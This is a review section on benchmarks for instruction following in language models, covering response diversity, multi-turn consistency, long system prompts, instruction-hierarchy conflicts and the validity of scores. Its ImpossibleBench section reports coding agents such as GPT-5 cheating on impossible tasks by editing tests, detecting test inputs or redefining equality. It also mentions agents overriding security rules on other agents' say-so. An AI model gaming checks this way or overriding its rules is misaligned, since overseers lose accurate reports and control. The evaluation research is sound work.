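Fifty copies of a slogan that scores 9 have an average of 9, and so do fifty different slogans that each score 9. Adding constraints does not help, because every copy of a five-word slogan also passes a check for five words. To measure variety, a test has to compare responses with one another:

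average similarity = sum of the similarities of all pairs / (n(n − 1) / 2)

*Artificial Hivemind* applied this measure to 100 queries from Infinity-Chat, a dataset of 26,070 open-ended queries taken from real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers collected 50 responses to each query from each of 25 models, which gives 1,225 pairs of responses for each model and query. They used another model to turn every response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Responses with nearly the same meaning have a similarity close to 1.

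A model's responses to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8 for 79% of model-query pairs, even with settings meant to encourage variety. Responses from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. For "Write a metaphor about time", the 1,250 responses formed two main clusters, one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Two versions of Qwen wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success.

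A sampling method designed to increase variety helped only a little, and 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. A user who wants different ideas therefore cannot rely on changing the sampling settings.

These similarities are hard to interpret without a human baseline, ideally people's answers to the same queries. Randomly paired responses to different queries had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, but any two answers to the same query share a topic, which raises their similarity. Fifty people writing metaphors about time would probably also mention rivers. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not describe current ones.

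Open-ended queries also raise a problem for automated judges. In one study, 25 people rated each response or chose between two responses. Language models and reward models matched the human ratings less well when people's preferences differed, even if the responses were of similar overall quality. A benchmark that gives each response a single quality score does not capture those differences in taste.

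### Instructions that last through a conversation

A user who sets a rule in the first message often expects the model to follow it in every later response. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models do this, along with three related abilities. It contains 273 conversations of up to ten turns, and the model writes only the final response.

| Ability | Conversations | Example |
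|---|---|---|
| Keeping an instruction from the first message | 69 | Recommend historical films without breaking an earlier rule about age ratings |
| Using facts that the user does not repeat | 113 | Suggest desserts for someone whose nut allergy came up earlier |
| Editing the right version | 41 | Go back to the schedule from before a certain change |
| Staying consistent with earlier answers | 50 | Tell a user who wants to skip a step that the step is still necessary |

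Language models drafted most of each conversation by playing both the user and the assistant, and people then edited it. The editors also wrote a yes-or-no question for each conversation, such as "Do any of the suggested desserts contain nuts?" An LLM judge that used these questions matched human verdicts 94% of the time, compared with 37% for a judge that read the whole conversation and applied general criteria.

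In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of six leading models, at 41.4%. The researchers had kept only conversations that at least three of them failed, so the scores understate how well the models would do in ordinary use.

Four of the six models kept to explicit instructions more often than they used facts the user had not repeated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 58.6% on instructions and 37.3% on facts. OpenAI's o1-preview and Llama 3.1 405B scored higher on facts, by 7 points or less. A test of explicit constraints would probably have overstated how well most of these models handle what a user leaves implicit.

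Scores have risen since then. In spring 2026, the public *MultiChallenge* ranking run by Scale AI, which made the benchmark, listed Meta's Muse Spark at 75.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 71.4% and GPT-5.4 Pro at 69.2%. Scale AI ranks all three joint first because their confidence intervals overlap. In February 2026, it had replaced the judge model and revised the questions for 54 of the 273 conversations. Even if the revisions had turned all 54 from fails into passes, they would explain only about 20 points of the 34-point rise in the top score, so much of the improvement is probably real.

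Settings can change a model's score considerably. In the ranking, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.0% without reasoning but 37.2% with maximum reasoning. Unfinished responses or another technical problem could cause a drop that large, so a developer would need to read the responses before concluding that reasoning made the model worse at conversation.

Conversations can also help a model, because a user can point out a mistake and ask again. *Ask, Fail, Repeat* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Meeseeks, a Chinese benchmark built around such corrections. If a model writes 410 words when the limit is 400, it receives that feedback and can try again, with up to three attempts in total. Reasoning models' lead shrank over the three attempts, and models without reasoning sometimes overtook them. A ranking based on first attempts may therefore be wrong for users who are willing to ask for corrections.

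### Long system prompts

An AI agent usually gets its rules from a system prompt written by the operator (the developer or company that deploys the model). *AGENTIF* uses the system prompts of 50 agents, 40 from public code and 10 from industrial use. GPT-4o drafted user requests for these prompts, and people rewrote the requests to resemble real ones. The resulting 707 instructions average 1,723 words, compared with fewer than 50 in IFEval.

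The benchmark has kinds of constraint that IFEval lacks. Conditional constraints apply only in certain cases. For example, a layout rule may apply only if the response contains a table. Tool constraints specify how the agent may use other software, including which functions it may call and what kind of input each accepts. A program checks some constraints, an LLM judge checks others, and some need both.

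GPT-4o scored 87.0% on IFEval but met only 58.5% of the constraints here. It met 65.8% of the formatting constraints, 43.2% of the tool constraints and 35.1% of the conditional ones. Other models were also weak on tool and conditional constraints. Long instructions may explain part of the drop, but a developer who tested only formatting would also have missed the types of constraint GPT-4o broke most often.

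None of the 15 models, all from early 2025 or before, followed every constraint in more than 27.2% of the instructions. OpenAI's o1-mini met 59.8% of constraints and followed 26.9% of instructions in full. If its failures were independent of one another, it would have fully followed only about 0.2% of instructions, so some agents' instructions must be much easier than others' or have far fewer constraints that apply. An average score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will work in any particular agent, and a developer has to test it with that agent's own system prompt.

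Training specifically for instruction following did not help much either. Two 7-billion-parameter models that academic researchers had developed for this purpose met 47.2% and 44.3% of the constraints. Mistral 7B Instruct, a general model of about the same size, met 46.8%.

### When instructions conflict

All the instructions in an IFEval prompt come from one source, so a model never has to decide whose to follow. In a product, the operator might require answers in English while the user asks for French, and a web page the model reads might contain other instructions. Developers usually want an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator's system message outranks the user's messages, and those outrank text returned by tools.

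*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested this order with 2,323 conflicts. In some, the user directly asks for something the operator has forbidden. Others are less obvious, as when the operator forbids the word "example" and the user asks for "a couple of examples". Across 32 model configurations, models followed the system message over the user in 84.6% of cases on average, and the user over tool text in 69.6%. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Models that did well when the user's request was the conflicting one did not always do well when the conflict came from tool text.

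A model that follows the system message may be responding to its official role, its position at the start of the input, or a label such as "operator policy". Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these factors by keeping the instructions the same and changing how they reached the model. In one scenario, up to five sources each require a different style for the names in a data file, and a program checks which style the model used. They tested 14 open-weight models, most of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 26 configurations.

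When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the configuration. When the instructions were in separate messages, the share fell to between 23% and 63%, and models followed the later one more often in 16 of the 26 configurations. Constraint benchmarks usually put all instructions in one message, so their results on instruction order may not hold in a conversation.

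The system role gave little protection to the operator's instructions. When an operator's instruction at the start conflicted with a later one, Qwen3-14B followed the operator's only 6% of the time with reasoning off and 17% with it on. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow an instruction hierarchy, and they usually followed the operator. For tasks that involved tools or writing files, all 26 configurations followed the operator's policy less often when it was in the system message than when the same text came first as a labelled user message.

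*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) also found large differences between the eight models it tested. Some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and for others it made no difference which of the two an instruction came from. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user, although its internal activity already indicated which instruction it would follow. Altering that activity raised its compliance with the system message from 13% to 53% on four conflicts.

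Not all of these results should count as failures. An operator who sets a style for names in a data file may be happy for a user to change it, while a rule about private data should hold whatever the user says. The best response to a real contradiction is often to mention it. Laddha and colleagues searched for wording typical of flagging a conflict or hedging, and found it in at most 2.92% of the replies that chose a side between two sources. The search may have missed some, but most of these replies clearly did neither.

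Conflicts also arise between agents. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) discusses an incident in which some agents treated messages from other agents as permission to override security rules in their system messages. It also finds that two existing training sets, from OpenAI and Nvidia, lack conflicts in which each instruction applies to the other. For example, the system message tells the model to wrap the user's message in XML tags, while the user tells it to swap the uppercase and lowercase letters in the system message. The study adds 9,544 training examples of this kind.

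### Passing the test or following the instruction

An agent that writes software can often run the tests that will decide whether its work passes. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, examined what agents do when those tests contradict the instructions. They started with two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, which has short programming problems, and SWE-bench, which has faults to repair in real software. They then made each task impossible in one of two ways:

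- Changing one expected result. If a function should return 4, the test now requires 5.
- Adding a contradictory test, so that the function must return both 4 and 5 for the same input.

The prompt told the agent to follow the written description, and to stop and report any faulty tests. A correct program fails the tests, so any pass means the agent violated the instructions. The researchers call the pass rate the cheating rate. For the SWE-bench tasks, they discarded any task where the original correct solution passed the altered tests.

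Agents cheated by editing the tests, writing code that recognised the test inputs, changing a function's output based on how many times it had run, or redefining when two values count as equal. The table shows how often GPT-5 cheated under different conditions.

| Tasks | Condition | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one result changed | Strict prompt | 76% |
| SWE-bench, contradictory tests | Strict prompt | 54% |
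| SWE-bench, contradictory tests | Looser prompt | 66% |
| SWE-bench, contradictory tests | Strict prompt, with an option to hand the task to a person | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one result changed | Strict prompt | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, contradictory tests | Looser prompt | 92% |
| LiveCodeBench, contradictory tests | Strict prompt | 1% |

An ordinary benchmark would not have shown most of this. The prompts that produced such different cheating rates on LiveCodeBench made no significant difference to scores on the original problems. A developer who chose a prompt by those scores might well have picked one that led to cheating.

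Some of the cheating under looser prompts may reflect unclear instructions. Under the loosest prompt, the agent had to implement the description and pass all the tests, which is impossible when the two conflict. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time under another prompt that didn't require passing the tests.

Giving models the option to involve a person also reduced o3's cheating rate, from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but lowered scores on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved those scores and stopped agents from editing the tests, but they could still cheat in other ways.

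The cheating rates measure how often agents from 2025 cheated on impossible tasks, not how often agents cheat in normal work. Training and prompts have changed since then, so a developer should repeat the test on the current agent. The method is easy to reuse because it needs only an existing benchmark and altered tests.

### Whether scores predict success in use

*Measuring what Matters*, a review of language-model benchmarks, recommends that test makers use a representative dataset and justify construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Test makers can check an instruction-following benchmark by comparing models' scores with user preferences or with success at real tasks.

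Such a comparison needs many models. Camassa and Shiller found a correlation of 0.55 between IFBench and instruction following against a pattern across 13 models, which gives an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.00 to 0.85. With 50 models and the same correlation, the interval would still run from 0.32 to 0.72.

The comparison also has to allow for general ability, since a better model may do well on both measures for unrelated reasons. The partial correlation removes this shared influence:

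r(score, use | ability) = (r_su − r_sa × r_ua) / √((1 − r_sa²)(1 − r_ua²))

Here r_su is the correlation between benchmark score and success in use, and r_sa and r_ua are the correlations of each with general ability. Suppose IFEval scores correlate at 0.7 with user preference, and both correlate at 0.8 with general ability. The partial correlation, controlling for general ability, is then only 0.17. IFEval would predict which models users prefer, but a measure of general ability alone would predict this almost as well as the two together.

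Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strongest model in *ComplexIF*, which tests checkable constraints in conversation. On XYBench's Stack Overflow questions, it mentioned a solution to the user's real problem 62% of the time, about as often as the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, at 64%. This rough comparison of two models cannot establish a correlation, but it shows that the best model at following checkable constraints is not necessarily better than others at addressing unstated goals.

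Evidence from education suggests that favouring models with higher benchmark scores can even make results worse. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared language models' behaviour with students' learning outcomes. Combining several models and giving more weight to those with better benchmark scores worsened the match with learning outcomes. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the measured error, and the models shared much of the rest. The benchmarks did not test instruction following, so the result is a reason not to assume that scores carry over, but it does not show how well IFEval or IFBench scores do.

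A correlation between benchmark scores and user satisfaction can also weaken once developers train for the benchmark. Verifier training raised constraint satisfaction but lowered response quality, so a model trained this way would score higher and probably satisfy users less, even if scores and user satisfaction had risen together in earlier models.

### What narrow tests do well

Many products need exact compliance. If an agent sends a date to a booking system in the wrong format, the booking may fail however well the agent understood the customer. Small error rates also add up over many tool calls. If an agent formats each call correctly 99% of the time and errors are independent, it will complete 100 calls without a formatting error only 37% of the time. For such products, a low score on the relevant constraints is a good reason to reject a model, though a high score is not enough to accept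 it.

Narrow tests also take much less time to build. Trained people took an average of 73.6 minutes to produce each MultiChallenge conversation with a draft from language models, and 154.4 minutes without one. At the faster rate, 273 conversations take about 335 hours. A program can add new constraints to thousands of requests in seconds, leaving only the combinations to check.

Because verifiers are consistent, they also make small differences easier to study. Laddha and colleagues scored 1,887,356 replies without an LLM judge. If they had used a judge that scored focus as unreliably as XYBench's does, they would have had trouble separating the effects of position, role and label. *ImpossibleBench* likewise bases its cheating rate on simple pass-or-fail results.

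Checkable constraints can therefore also help researchers study open-ended conditions. A tester can set a word limit at the start of a long conversation, have the operator and the user request different formats, or hide a keyword requirement in a 2,000-word system prompt, and then measure whether the model still complies. *How Language Models Choose Sides* used formatting, wording and style constraints for this reason, but leaves open whether its findings also apply to conflicts over meaning or safety.
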